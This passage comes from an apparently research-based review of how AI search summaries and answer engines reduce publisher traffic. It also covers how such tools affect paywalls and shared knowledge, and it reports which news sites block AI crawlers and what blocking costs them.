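The publishers that stay open also have less money for new work. In the model, new content depends on the search income of the sites still open. Existing content loses value faster as *e* rises, because publishers move towards live data and other perishable material that an engine can't reuse for long. There is some evidence that publishers are changing formats. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that interactive elements on news sites grew by 68 percent relative to retail sites, while the growth of text did not speed up. This shows a move to material that is harder to copy but not necessarily more perishable, since an interactive map can last as long as an article.

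The erosion threshold is the value of *e* at which new content only just replaces what is lost. The crawlable web shrinks to a smaller but stable size if *e* is below this threshold, and dwindles towards nothing if *e* is above it.

In Peyronnet's numerical example, the closing cost is 0.3, the first publisher leaves when *e* passes 0.70, and the threshold is about 0.74. By the time anyone leaves, the amount of useful content has already fallen from 92 percent of its maximum to 33 percent, because the open sites earn less and their work goes out of date faster. Most of the damage in the example therefore comes from lower revenue among the publishers who stay, before any adverse selection begins. Lowering the closing cost to 0.1 and keeping the other numbers moves the threshold down to about 0.56. With those numbers, the web described in the lower rows of the table is heading for extinction.

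An engine that cares about its long-run supply of pages would stop short of the threshold. Competition makes this harder, because an engine that holds back bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with its rivals. In the example, a single far-sighted engine keeps about 54 percent of the value, while two keep about 62 percent each, five keep 69 percent and 50 keep 72 percent. Far-sighted engines approach the threshold without crossing it, provided that each further increase in *e* does at least as much damage as the one before. But with four or more engines, there is a second equilibrium in which all of them keep everything and none can revive the web alone. The outcome is worse still if engines consider only today's answers, since with these numbers seven such engines are enough to make keeping everything the best move for each.

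Peyronnet assumes that, for a fixed set of pages, users always prefer a direct answer to a visit, but still finds that they would be better off in the long run with fewer direct answers than even a single far-sighted engine would provide. This is because direct answers reduce the pages that later answers can draw on. If a direct answer is worth twice as much to a user as a visit, the best rate for users in the example is about 0.35. A company or regulator guided by user satisfaction will miss this, because satisfaction with the existing pages keeps rising with *e* even past the threshold.

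### How much rests on the assumptions

The order in which publishers leave depends on the assumption that closing costs each of them the same amount. Zhao and Berman estimate that large news publishers lost about 7 percent of their visits after blocking AI crawlers, but the estimates for smaller ones are too imprecise to compare. The same percentage loss costs a big earner more than a small one. If the closing cost were fully proportional to quality, the best publishers would no longer leave first, and in the worked case every publisher would want to close as soon as *e* passed 0.5. Some costs are fixed, such as setting up a subscription system or hiring a lawyer to negotiate a licence. But these are harder for small sites to afford, so the first publishers to leave may be the largest rather than the best. Peyronnet notes that popular sites restrict AI crawlers more often than others, but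 popularity is an imperfect guide to quality.

The model also assumes that subscribers and AI companies can see quality and pay in proportion to it. If subscribers can't judge a site before they pay, and every closed site therefore earns the same, the worst publishers leave first, because they give up the least income from search visits. The truth is probably between these cases, with well-known publishers able to sell their work and unknown ones unable to, whatever its quality. Whether search visits reward quality matters much less. As long as subscribers can judge quality, good publishers would leave first even if every open page earned the same from visits, because they would still earn more from subscribers.

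Donations and direct visits help pay for new work, though the erosion threshold leaves them out. They don't affect the decision to close, because a publisher gets them either way. Public funding changes more. A weather service that has to publish its forecasts free has nothing to sell and no reason to leave the open web. If a fifth of publishers at every level of quality are like this, the average quality of open sites in the worked case is 0.31 instead of 0.125 when *e* is 0.8, and some of the best sources are still among them. The open web also can't shrink to nothing while somebody pays for new work regardless of traffic.

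In this model, a publisher is closed if an engine can't crawl its pages without paying. A publisher that sells a licence to an AI company but leaves its pages free to people therefore counts as closed, so the theorem doesn't settle what the public can read.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Even if no publisher left, the open web could also lose good material if people stopped producing it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. A doctor who works through a hard diagnosis learns about the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. Helping the patient gives the doctor a reason to make the effort, but the added medical knowledge mostly benefits other people.

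An AI agent that advises on the particular case weakens that reason. Each doctor who relies on it may decide better today, while the profession learns less. Shared knowledge also ages, because new diseases and new treatments appear, so a generation that adds too little passes on less than it inherited. With *X* for the precision of general knowledge, *E* for the total effort of the generation, *a* for how much each unit of effort adds and *d* for the rate of change in the world, the model's rule is:

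next generation's *X* = 1 / (*d* + 1 / (*X* + *aE*))

Less general knowledge makes further learning less rewarding, which can set off a spiral if effort responds strongly enough to its reward. Economists measure this response as an elasticity. An elasticity of 4 means that a 10 percent fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third. When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort people choose therefore falls faster than the effort needed, and a small stock of knowledge drains away. A sufficiently accurate AI agent then makes collapse certain from any starting point. If the elasticity is below 4, AI still reduces general knowledge, but a small stock does not drain away.

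In this model, people live on separate islands and learn only from others on their own island. Larger islands support more effort, more knowledge and higher welfare, so sharing knowledge more widely always helps. If verified knowledge moved into separate collections, each open only to its subscribers, the islands would in effect shrink. In the long run, everyone would know less, including the subscribers.

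Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the crucial elasticity. They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues partly meet this objection in an extension of their model where AI generates some general knowledge, and the collapse then stops short of zero. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's results on stability would change if it included overlapping generations and people with different preferences. Someone who answers strangers' questions for pleasure, for example, won't stop because an AI model has become more accurate.

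Contributors may also move their effort elsewhere instead of stopping. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that reasoning once visible on public forums may now take place in private chats and company wikis. *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* describes a "quasi-enclosure" in which contributions that might have gone to a commons collect in private pools of data, and companies offer the results back to the public as heavily subsidised club goods. On this account, the knowledge survives and programmers still help one another through the model, but they have access only as long as a company chooses to offer it on those terms.

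Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Acemoglu and colleagues. In Gans's model, contributors to a site like Stack Overflow want questions answered but would rather someone else did the work. When AI answers the easy questions, the ones that reach the site are harder, and each contributor thinks it less likely that someone else will answer them. Contributors then have less reason to wait, so they take on problems they would previously have left alone.

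Suppose personal costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an answer's existence is worth 1 to each contributor. Suppose also that the common cost of answering exceeds the personal satisfaction by 0.2, and that each round of waiting loses a tenth of the value. Without AI, contributors answer when their cost is below 0.18. If AI handles everything below 0.10, they answer up to 0.24, so more problems get solved even though people do less of the answering.

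Stack Overflow's early experience fits this, since questions that combined topics in new ways rose slightly after ChatGPT appeared. The later fall of about 99 percent in all questions is harder to interpret. It could match the extreme case of Gans's model, in which AI can answer everything that contributors would have taken on, so contributions stop and society is still better off. It could also be the early stage of a collapse of shared knowledge. Which reading is right depends on whether old answers keep their value. They do in Gans's model, where knowledge doesn't age, but software changes constantly, and someone has to work out what the new version does. An AI model could now do that by testing the software itself, in which case Gans's optimism may hold for programming and fail for facts that somebody has to go out and collect. Gans also warns that a site funded by advertising may lose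 too much revenue to cover its fixed costs, leaving even willing contributors with nowhere to post.

### How to tell the two routes apart

Both routes end with good material behind a barrier, so a count of paywalls can't distinguish them. Other observations could.

| What to look at | Pollution route | Lost-income route |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects affected first | Those where errors are costly and hard to spot, such as drug doses | Those where a short answer replaces the visit, such as definitions |
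| Demand for subscriptions | Rises, even at publishers with steady traffic | May stay flat while more publishers charge |
| Pages free to people but closed to AI crawlers | No particular reason for them | Common |
| Better filtering of junk by search engines | Brings readers back to free pages | Makes little difference |

Both pollution and lost income can raise the share of bad free pages, so a rise alone is not strong evidence for the pollution route. If sites of quality below 0.2 count as unreliable, and publishers who close shut out readers as well as crawlers, then a fifth of free sites in the worked case are unreliable at the start. Once the engine keeps 80 percent of the value, only sites of quality 0.25 or less remain free, and four-fifths of those are unreliable. The average number of checks needed to find a reliable page rises from 1.25 to 5, though nobody has written a new bad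 page. More readers then have reason to subscribe, which raises what closed publishers can earn and leads the best of those still open to close too. The order of events would distinguish the two routes in such a case, because on the lost-income route visits fall before reliability does.

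## Are publishers losing readers to AI answers and turning to paywalls?

If publishers are adding paywalls because they have lost income, visits to their sites should fall before the paywalls go up. Most research on those visits concerns Google's AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that usually appear above the links on Google's results page. Google released them to all its American users in May 2024 and extended them to more than 100 countries that October.

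Publishers also worried about earlier services that stood between them and their readers, but those services mostly helped them. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) cites two cases involving Google News. Other publishers lost visits when Associated Press stories disappeared from it, and Spanish publishers lost visits when it became unavailable in Spain in 2014. But Google News listed headlines and links, so people still had to click to read the story, whereas an AI Overview often gives them no reason to click.

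### What an AI summary does to clicks

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1 percent of the time. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

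Differences in the type of search may explain some of this gap. Google produced a summary for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word, but only 8 percent of those with one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit a website, but someone who asks when the clocks go back might not have clicked on anything even without a summary, because they only want a date. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so it will have misclassified some.

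*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment that avoided the first problem by randomly choosing who saw the summaries. In January 2026, the researchers had 1,065 Americans install a desktop Chrome extension. It removed every Overview for 374 of them, moving the other results up to fill the space, and left Google unchanged for another 396. Over 95 percent of people in these two groups either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. The table shows what they did over two weeks and about 70,000 searches.

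| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, where Google produced an Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, all other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click, all other searches | 50% | 47% |

When an Overview appeared, it cut clicks to other websites by 38 percent, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8 percent. The extension changed nothing on searches without an Overview, and the small differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, which suggests that the groups were otherwise alike.

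The loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 percent of them. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.32 times with the Overview and 0.60 times without it. Overviews further down the page made no difference to clicks. But Google chooses the position, so the searches with lower Overviews may have been of a different kind.

Google has said that the clicks publishers still get from pages with Overviews are higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left immediately. People who saw Overviews also didn't rate their searches as better or easier than people who didn't see them. Clicks on Google's advertisements didn't change measurably, even though publishers lost visits.

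Overviews appeared on 42 percent of searches in the experiment, so the loss averaged over all searches is about 15 percent of clicks to outside websites. That figure comes from frequent desktop users over two weeks, and people searching on phones may behave differently. The loss will probably grow if Google shows Overviews more often. The remaining 295 participants had all their searches sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Those who kept using it clicked through to publishers even less, but this result is only suggestive because so many of the 295 dropped out or found ways around AI Mode.

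### Did Wikipedia lose 15 percent of its visits, or 5?

A February 2026 version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's study estimated that AI Overviews cut visits to English Wikipedia by about 15 percent, but their revised estimate is about 5 percent. The earlier figure is the most widely quoted estimate of how AI answers affect an open-access source, and Peyronnet's paper cites it.

Both versions use a method called difference-in-differences. Google introduced Overviews in the United States first, so they affected English Wikipedia much more than other language editions. If readership of the same articles would otherwise have followed the same trend in each language, any extra fall in English can be attributed to Overviews. The February version compared 52,262 English articles with their counterparts in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, before and after Google began testing Overviews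 in March 2024.

The averages published with that version show where most of the 15 percent comes from. The right-hand column pools the four comparison languages.

| Daily views per article | English | Comparison languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,458 | 153 |
| After | 1,216 | 133 |
| Fall in views | 242 | 21 |
| Fall in percent | 17% | 14% |

The February version compared numbers of views. The average English article lost 242 of its 1,458 views, and the average article in the other languages lost 21. The difference, 221 views, is 15 percent of 1,458. But the average article in the other languages had only 153 views, so it could never have lost 242. In percentage terms, English articles kept 83.4 percent of their views and the others kept 86.5 percent, so English readership fell by only 3 to 4 percent relative to the rest. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan gave reasons for using numbers of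 views, including that a publisher's income depends on them. But the 15 percent figure mostly reflects the size of English Wikipedia rather than the effect of Overviews.

The revised version compares proportional changes and counts only visits from search engines. It uses German and French as the comparison languages, with about half a million articles for each. English search visits fell by 5.45 percent relative to German and 4.82 percent relative to French, or roughly 100 million fewer visits a month.

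These estimates are better, but they still depend on which language is used for comparison. A comparison with Japanese over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.5 percent, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat it only as evidence of the effect's direction because the Japanese edition has a different kind of audience. The trends also differed a little before Overviews arrived. The German result stays clearly below zero only if later departures from a shared trend were at most 40 percent as large as the biggest earlier one. For French, the limit is 35 percent. A fall is likely, and the best available estimate is about 5 percent.

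A 5 percent fall is compatible with the much larger loss in the experiment. In early 2025, Pew found Overviews on 18 percent of searches. If each one removes 0.23 clicks, a site with only American readers would lose about 7 percent of its search visits. English Wikipedia also has many readers outside the United States, who got Overviews later.

### What happened to total traffic?

Counts of total traffic cover more than these studies do, but they can't isolate the effect of AI. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that people were viewing Wikipedia about 8 percent less than in the same months of 2024. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, the foundation discovered the decline only after it traced unusually heavy, human-looking traffic around May 2025 to bots built to evade detection and reclassified several months of visits. The foundation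 attributes the decline to AI search and social platforms, but a comparison of two years can't show how much each contributed.

Commercial trackers also have difficulty detecting disguised bots. Pew Research Center reported that bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, counting only the bots that Wikimedia recognised. If trackers count some bots as people, a publisher can lose human readers without any fall in its recorded traffic.

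The timing of newspapers' traffic losses partly fits the lost-income route. Using estimates from the tracking firms SimilarWeb and Semrush, Zhao and Berman found that before May 2024, direct visits to news sites were declining moderately while visits from search held steady. Both fell after Google introduced Overviews and, in August 2024, changed its ranking system. Those two changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate in traffic data. Overviews also don't explain the fall in direct visits well, since people who go straight to a newspaper's site never see a results page.

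The losses so far are smaller than some forecasts. Brookings' *Connecting the dots* (2024) quoted the research firm Gartner's prediction that search traffic to the web would fall 25 percent by 2026. But the experiment's 15 percent covers only Overviews and omits people who ask a chatbot instead of searching.

In Peyronnet's model, *e* is the share of a page's value that the engine keeps. If lost clicks are a rough guide to *e*, it was about 0.15 for the average site in early 2026 and about 0.4 for a site whose searches all bring up an Overview. In the model's worked example, no publisher closes until *e* reaches 0.5. The example uses illustrative numbers, but it shows that real losses of this size could lead few publishers to close.

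### How a publisher chooses what to charge for

A hard paywall shows non-subscribers little more than a headline. The Times of London put one up in 2010. A metered paywall lets everyone read a set number of free articles a month. The New York Times started with 20 in 2011 and cut that to 10 a year later. A dynamic paywall uses software to predict from reading habits who is likely to subscribe, and gives those readers fewer free articles. A registration wall requires an email address instead of payment, and the publisher can use the address for newsletters and better-targeted advertising.

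The number of sites with paywalls is a poor measure of how much people can read, because metered sites offer some articles for free. Someone who follows one link a month to a metered newspaper may never have to pay.

The choice between advertising and subscriptions depends on how much people read and how many of them would pay. Suppose a reader opens *V* pages a month, each page earns *a* in advertising, and a subscription costs *P* a month. If everyone who doesn't subscribe leaves, a hard paywall earns as much as a free site when:

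share of readers who subscribe = *a* × *V* / *P*

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that display advertising earns a publisher about $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At that rate, a reader who opens 20 pages a month brings in 18 to 62 cents a month. If a subscription is $10 a month, a paywall breaks even when between 1.8 and 6.2 percent of readers subscribe. This estimate excludes the cost of running a subscription system and any revenue from advertising shown to subscribers.

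Losing readers to AI answers makes a paywall more attractive only if the readers lost were less likely to subscribe than those who remain. That is plausible, since someone who just wants to check a film's running time is unlikely to subscribe. If AI answers instead took away a fifth of every kind of reader, advertising income and potential subscription income would both fall by a fifth, and the publisher would have no new reason to prefer one to the other.

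Most publishers can also avoid choosing between a free site and a hard paywall by using a meter, which lets each reader open a set number of pages before having to pay. For example, a site might have 900 passing visitors a month who open two pages each and 100 regulars who open 50 each, with advertising at $20 per thousand views. If the site is free, it earns $136 a month. With a hard paywall at $10 a month, it needs 14 subscribers to match that. With a meter that allows ten free pages, it needs only eight, because the visitors' pages and the regulars' first ten still earn $56 from advertising.

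If AI answers remove 40 percent of the passing visitors, the free site earns about $122, and the hard paywall needs 13 subscribers instead of 14. The meter still needs eight, because it loses as much advertising income as the free site. Losing these visitors reduces the publisher's income but gives it almost no new reason to charge.

Losing visits doesn't necessarily lead publishers to add paywalls. A publisher that can no longer cover its costs may start charging, but the sites that lose the most visits, such as recipe collections and pages of definitions, depend on passing visitors and have few regular readers to charge. They are more likely to cut staff or close. Many subscribers also first discover a publication through search, so losing visits now can mean fewer subscriptions later.

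News publishers first responded by trying to earn more from advertising. Zhao and Berman found that the advertising and targeting technology on news pages grew by 50 percent relative to retail sites between ChatGPT's release and the launch of Google's AI Overviews. They found no fall in editorial hiring compared with other roles, and the editorial share of publishers' job postings rose over time.

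### Paywalls before and after ChatGPT

Paywalls were already common at newspapers before AI could have had much influence. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, found in 2019 that more than two-thirds of leading newspapers in the United States and six European countries charged for some online content. The older cause was the loss of print income. According to figures cited by Brookings, the weekday circulation of American daily newspapers fell from 55.8 million in 2000 to 24.2 million in 2020.

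Some publishers have added paywalls since then, and others have dropped them. CNN and Reuters, two of the best-known sources of free news, began charging some online readers in October 2024, a few months after Google's AI Overviews arrived in the United States. This timing fits the idea that publishers charge readers to replace income lost to AI answers, but it is weak evidence on its own, since both were following competitors that had charged for years. The Chicago Sun-Times dropped its paywall in October 2022, after a public radio organisation bought the paper, and now relies partly on donations. Time magazine dropped its paywall in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release.

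The share of people who pay for online news has hardly changed. The Reuters Institute's annual survey, the *Digital News Report*, found in early 2022, before ChatGPT, that about 17 percent of people in a group of richer countries had done so. Reporterzy.info, a Polish site about the media, gives figures of 17 to 18 percent for 2023 to 2025. The site suggests that the share could reach 25 percent before 2030 if publishers bundle news with other services and more governments cut the tax on subscriptions, but the recent trend shows no sign of such a rise.

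This counts against the pollution route, in which unreliable free pages push readers towards paid ones. Machine-generated text grew from almost nothing to a substantial part of the web in those years, but the share of people paying for news did not visibly rise. The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment also counts against it, because worry about fakes did not make people willing to pay more. The flat share is consistent with the lost-income route, but it is equally consistent with the older trend.

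Total subscriptions can stay steady while the largest publishers gain a larger share of them. The New York Times grew from about 9.6 million subscribers at the end of 2022 to more than 12 million by late 2025. Its subscriptions also include games and recipes, so part of that growth is not evidence of demand for verified news.

Some local journalists think they are already losing subscribers to AI summaries. In interviews for *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026), two of them said that people are less willing to pay when Google shows them a summary. Some also complained that AI systems bypass paywalls, though another disagreed, saying that the systems collect material that is already public, much of it inaccurate. The share of people paying had not fallen by 2025, which suggests that summaries were not putting off many subscribers. But the survey that measured this took place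 in January and February, when Pew's panel was seeing summaries on fewer than one search in five, so summaries could still have had an effect later.

### Who pays?

Willingness to pay varies enormously between countries. In Norway, roughly four in ten people pay for online news. In Spain, 9.5 percent did so in the year before the 2026 survey reported in University of Navarra's *Subscription, utility, and brand* (2026), compared with an average of 15 percent. (That average may cover a different set of countries from the earlier 17 to 18 percent, so it isn't evidence of a fall.)

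In Spain, 23 percent of people who say they are extremely interested in politics pay for news, against 4 percent of those with no interest. A 2025 Pew survey found that in the United States, people with university degrees and people with higher incomes are more likely to pay. The gap between readers who pay and readers who don't therefore tends to follow existing differences in education, income and political interest.

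The University of Navarra reports that 29 percent of Spanish subscribers pay for content they enjoy, 29 percent for useful news they can't get free, 25 percent to support journalism's role in society and 24 percent because of a discount. These reasons don't suggest that subscribers are trying to avoid bad information. Useful news is the closest of them to verified knowledge, but it could include a regional newspaper's football coverage as well as an investigation into a bank.

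### Is the truth paywalled while the lies are free?

In his 2020 essay *The Truth Is Paywalled But the Lies Are Free*, the American writer Nathan J. Robinson complained that good newspapers and academic journals charge readers, while propaganda sites are free. People who want to persuade will happily give their work away, but publishers often can't because they have to pay reporters. AI strengthens the argument because it has made persuasive text almost free to produce.

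The effect on readers depends on how they respond to a paywall. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 1 percent of Americans who come across paywalls said they usually pay. About half look for the information somewhere else, and about a third give up. For those who look elsewhere, the quality of the next free page matters most.

Free coverage of major national and international news is often good. The BBC's news site is free to read in Britain, the Associated Press publishes many of its reports without charge, and ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, lets other outlets republish most of its stories for free. Free outlets also report what paid ones discover, so when the Financial Times breaks a story about a bank, non-subscribers usually know the main points by the evening.

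AI summaries may direct some people to better free sources. Pew found that government websites made up 6 percent of the sources cited in Google's summaries, compared with 2 percent in ordinary search results. News sites made up 5 percent of both. Few people click on the citations, so the benefit depends on whether the summary reports its sources correctly.

The slogan fits local news much better. If only one newspaper sends a reporter to the planning committee and it charges for the story, there may be no other news report, free or paid. Someone who searches for the decision but doesn't subscribe will find the council's minutes, a post by an angry neighbour, or nothing.

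Making news free may still do little for people who aren't already looking for it. In an experiment published in 2024, the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Tori Gorton offered 2,529 Pennsylvanians a free online subscription to a leading newspaper in their state. Only 44 accepted, and the offer had little detectable effect on what people knew about politics. This suggests that most of the large difference in knowledge between subscribers and everyone else would remain if newspapers stopped charging. But the experiment doesn't show that paywalls are harmless, because it tested an unprompted offer rather than a paywall that blocks an article someone has just tried to open.

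## Which sites shut out AI crawlers, and what does it cost them?

In Peyronnet's model, a publisher leaves the open web once it shuts out an answer engine's crawler, even if people can still read every page for free. Many sites have started refusing AI crawlers since August 2023, when OpenAI announced GPTBot, the crawler that collects text to train its models.

### What a refusal can enforce

Sites usually refuse AI crawlers with a few lines in robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. One line names a crawler and the next lists the parts of the site it should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, and the site's owner has to know each crawler's name. There are many, and OpenAI alone uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages during a conversation. According to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025), 578,000 sites mentioned GPTBot in robots.txt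 by November 2023. Only 2,382 mentioned Anthropic's ClaudeBot that December.

Earlier tests found that the big AI companies' crawlers generally respect robots.txt. But *Reuters has started blocking AI bots* (Roush, 2026) cites a finding by Tollbit, which sells publishers tools for managing bots, that 30 percent of AI bots' page fetches in late 2025 broke explicit rules. Both findings could be true if most violations came from little-known bots, or from tools that fetch a page because a user asked about it.

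A server can also refuse to send the page. Each request carries a label, the user agent, that names the program making it, and the server returns an error if that name is on its blocklist. This stops crawlers that give their real names, but one that poses as an ordinary browser gets through unless the server also checks its network address or behaviour. Blocking a company's crawler may also remove the site from that company's search results. Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, describes how Bay City News, a local outlet in California, turned to blocking after bots ignored its request to stay out.

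A login is the hardest barrier to get past because the server sends the text only to account holders, who have usually agreed to terms that forbid copying. It is also the only one of these barriers that routinely shuts out human readers.

### Reputable sites and misinformation sites

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. They searched each site's robots.txt for rules about 63 AI crawlers. They also requested each homepage under two names associated with Anthropic, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, to see which servers refused.

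| Share of sites that | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Bar at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, among sites with a valid file | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| The same, among all working sites | 58% | 7% |
| Refuse ClaudeBot at the server | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Refuse Anthropic-AI at the server | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Refuse both at the server | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The gap in how often sites with good and poor records for accuracy use robots.txt to block AI crawlers is very large, but the comparison leaves out sites with mixed records.

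Among reputable sites, the share barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. Much of the later change came from reputable sites adding more crawlers to their block lists. The share barring GPTBot stayed at about 52 percent from May 2024 to May 2025, while the share barring ClaudeBot rose from 6.5 to 42 percent. In July 2024, 26 reputable sites that had let Perplexity's crawler read some of their pages barred it completely, apparently in response to reports a month earlier that it ignored robots.txt.

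Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that popularity doesn't fully explain why reputable sites block more, though popular sites might have more staff to manage crawlers. Among sites that block a crawler, they found that the two groups had similar popularity rankings only within roughly the 10,000 most visited sites. Because this comparison leaves out sites that don't block, it can't show whether equally popular sites in the two groups block equally often.

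Of the 14 misinformation sites among those 10,000 that the researchers could reach, four (29 percent) barred an AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general, so popularity probably matters. With so few sites, the true rate could be from 8 to 58 percent, but even the top of that range is slightly below the rate for reputable sites of all sizes.

Ownership may explain some of the gap too. A newspaper chain can set one policy for all its titles, so the 1,908 reputable sites with a block represent far fewer than 1,908 decisions. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026), an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab, gives an example. In January 2026, Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites that barred the Internet Archive's crawlers, and one company, USA Today Co., owned about 80 percent of them.

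### Why servers tell a different story

Misinformation sites refuse ClaudeBot at the server about as often as reputable sites do. The 16.9 and 9.8 percent figures differ because they count only sites that refuse both ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, and Anthropic says that Anthropic-AI isn't its crawler. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found sites that barred Anthropic-AI or another name Anthropic doesn't recognise but failed to bar ClaudeBot, which Anthropic does use.

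Many of these owners may never have decided to refuse AI crawlers. A hosting or security company can block bots for all its customers, as Cloudflare does, whether their sites are reputable or not. The robots.txt files support this explanation. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both names had matching rules in its file. Of the 486 reputable sites that refused both, 47 percent had matching rules, which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues take as a sign that those sites' policies are more consistent. However, about 42 percent of all reputable sites in the May 2025 snapshot barred ClaudeBot in robots.txt, so the sites that refused at the server were only slightly more likely to have such a rule than reputable sites overall.

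The server test probably also missed some of the sites that block crawlers most strictly, because it excluded the about one in eight working sites that did not return their homepage to the researchers' own crawler.

### How much text is closed?

Longpre and colleagues measured the share of text that was restricted rather than the share of sites, because a count of sites gives a village newsletter the same weight as the New York Times. They audited 14,000 of the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of training text drawn from Common Crawl. They used archived copies to trace how each site's robots.txt and terms of service changed between 2016 and April 2024. They counted text as restricted if its site completely barred a crawler run by at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and the Internet Archive.

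In about a year, the restricted share of the three collections rose from roughly 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. Among news sites in that group, it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

Most of the sites labeled "restricted" barred only some crawlers. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9 percent of the text barred OpenAI, compared with 9.8 percent for Google's AI crawler, 4.1 percent for Meta and 1.0 percent for Google's search crawler. Some of the difference may reflect which crawlers site owners had heard of, rather than stronger objections to particular companies.

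Terms of service restricted about 45 percent of the text in C4, far more than robots.txt did. Most crawlers ignore such terms, although a publisher may be able to enforce them in court. A site's terms and its robots.txt were often inconsistent, and some sites forbade crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 7 to 11 percent of the text from the largest sources would close to AI crawlers by April 2025. The later counts cover sites rather than text, so they can't test this forecast directly, but they suggest that the surge in blocking among reputable news sites was largely over by early 2024.

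Since then, some publishers have switched from blocking listed crawlers to blocking all AI bots except those they have approved. Reuters and Time now do this, as The Atlantic and People Inc. already did, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. They no longer have to keep track of new crawlers to block, but Reuters sets its rule in robots.txt, which bots can ignore.

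Large publishers also treat training and retrieval differently. FT Strategies, a consultancy owned by the Financial Times, found that 39 large publishers completely barred OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but only 16 barred its search crawler. Press Gazette reports that the marketing firm BuzzStream checked the 50 biggest news sites for 11 AI crawlers and found that 34 percent of the sites barred all of them and 14 percent barred none. Thirty-two of the 50 allowed Perplexity's retrieval crawler. Many publishers, then, are withholding their work from future models but still hope that current chatbots will send them readers.

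### What blocking cost the largest publishers

Zhao and Berman's estimate that blocking reduced large publishers' visits by about 7 percent comes from a study of 30 heavily visited news sites, including CNN, the New York Times and ESPN. Of these, 24 blocked an AI crawler at some point, and about three-quarters of the 30 blocked one of OpenAI's. Like Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan in their Wikipedia study, Zhao and Berman used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in visits at sites that blocked with the change at sites that had not blocked by then. Because sites blocked in different weeks, they made a separate comparison for each week's group and averaged the results over the first six weeks. They used data from before May 2024 to exclude the effect of Google's AI Overviews.

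SimilarWeb's estimates show a 7.1 percent fall in traffic, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 percent. Some of that fall could be bot traffic, since blocking crawlers may lower recorded visits even if no readers leave. The best check is Comscore's panel, which records the desktop browsing of American households. It shows a similar fall of 6.3 percent, but the interval runs from a fall of 14 percent to a rise of 2 percent, so a loss of human readers is plausible but unproven.

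Zhao and Berman ran several checks that make other explanations less likely. Traffic at the two groups of sites followed similar trends before the blocks. When the researchers gave sites random blocking dates, the effect disappeared. Nineteen of the 24 sites made no other changes to robots.txt around that time.

Even so, a loss of this size is hard to explain. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But barring a training crawler doesn't change models already in use, and they acknowledge that AI products sent publishers little traffic before May 2024. It would be surprising if either fewer mentions or fewer referrals made a major newspaper lose one visit in fourteen within six weeks. The comparison is also weak because only six sites never blocked the crawlers. With so few sites, seasonal differences in traffic,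 such as those between CNN and a sports site like 247Sports, could distort the result.

The effect may also be temporary. After about 20 weeks, the estimates were still negative but no longer statistically significant. News sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no sign of a loss, although traffic estimates are less reliable for small sites.

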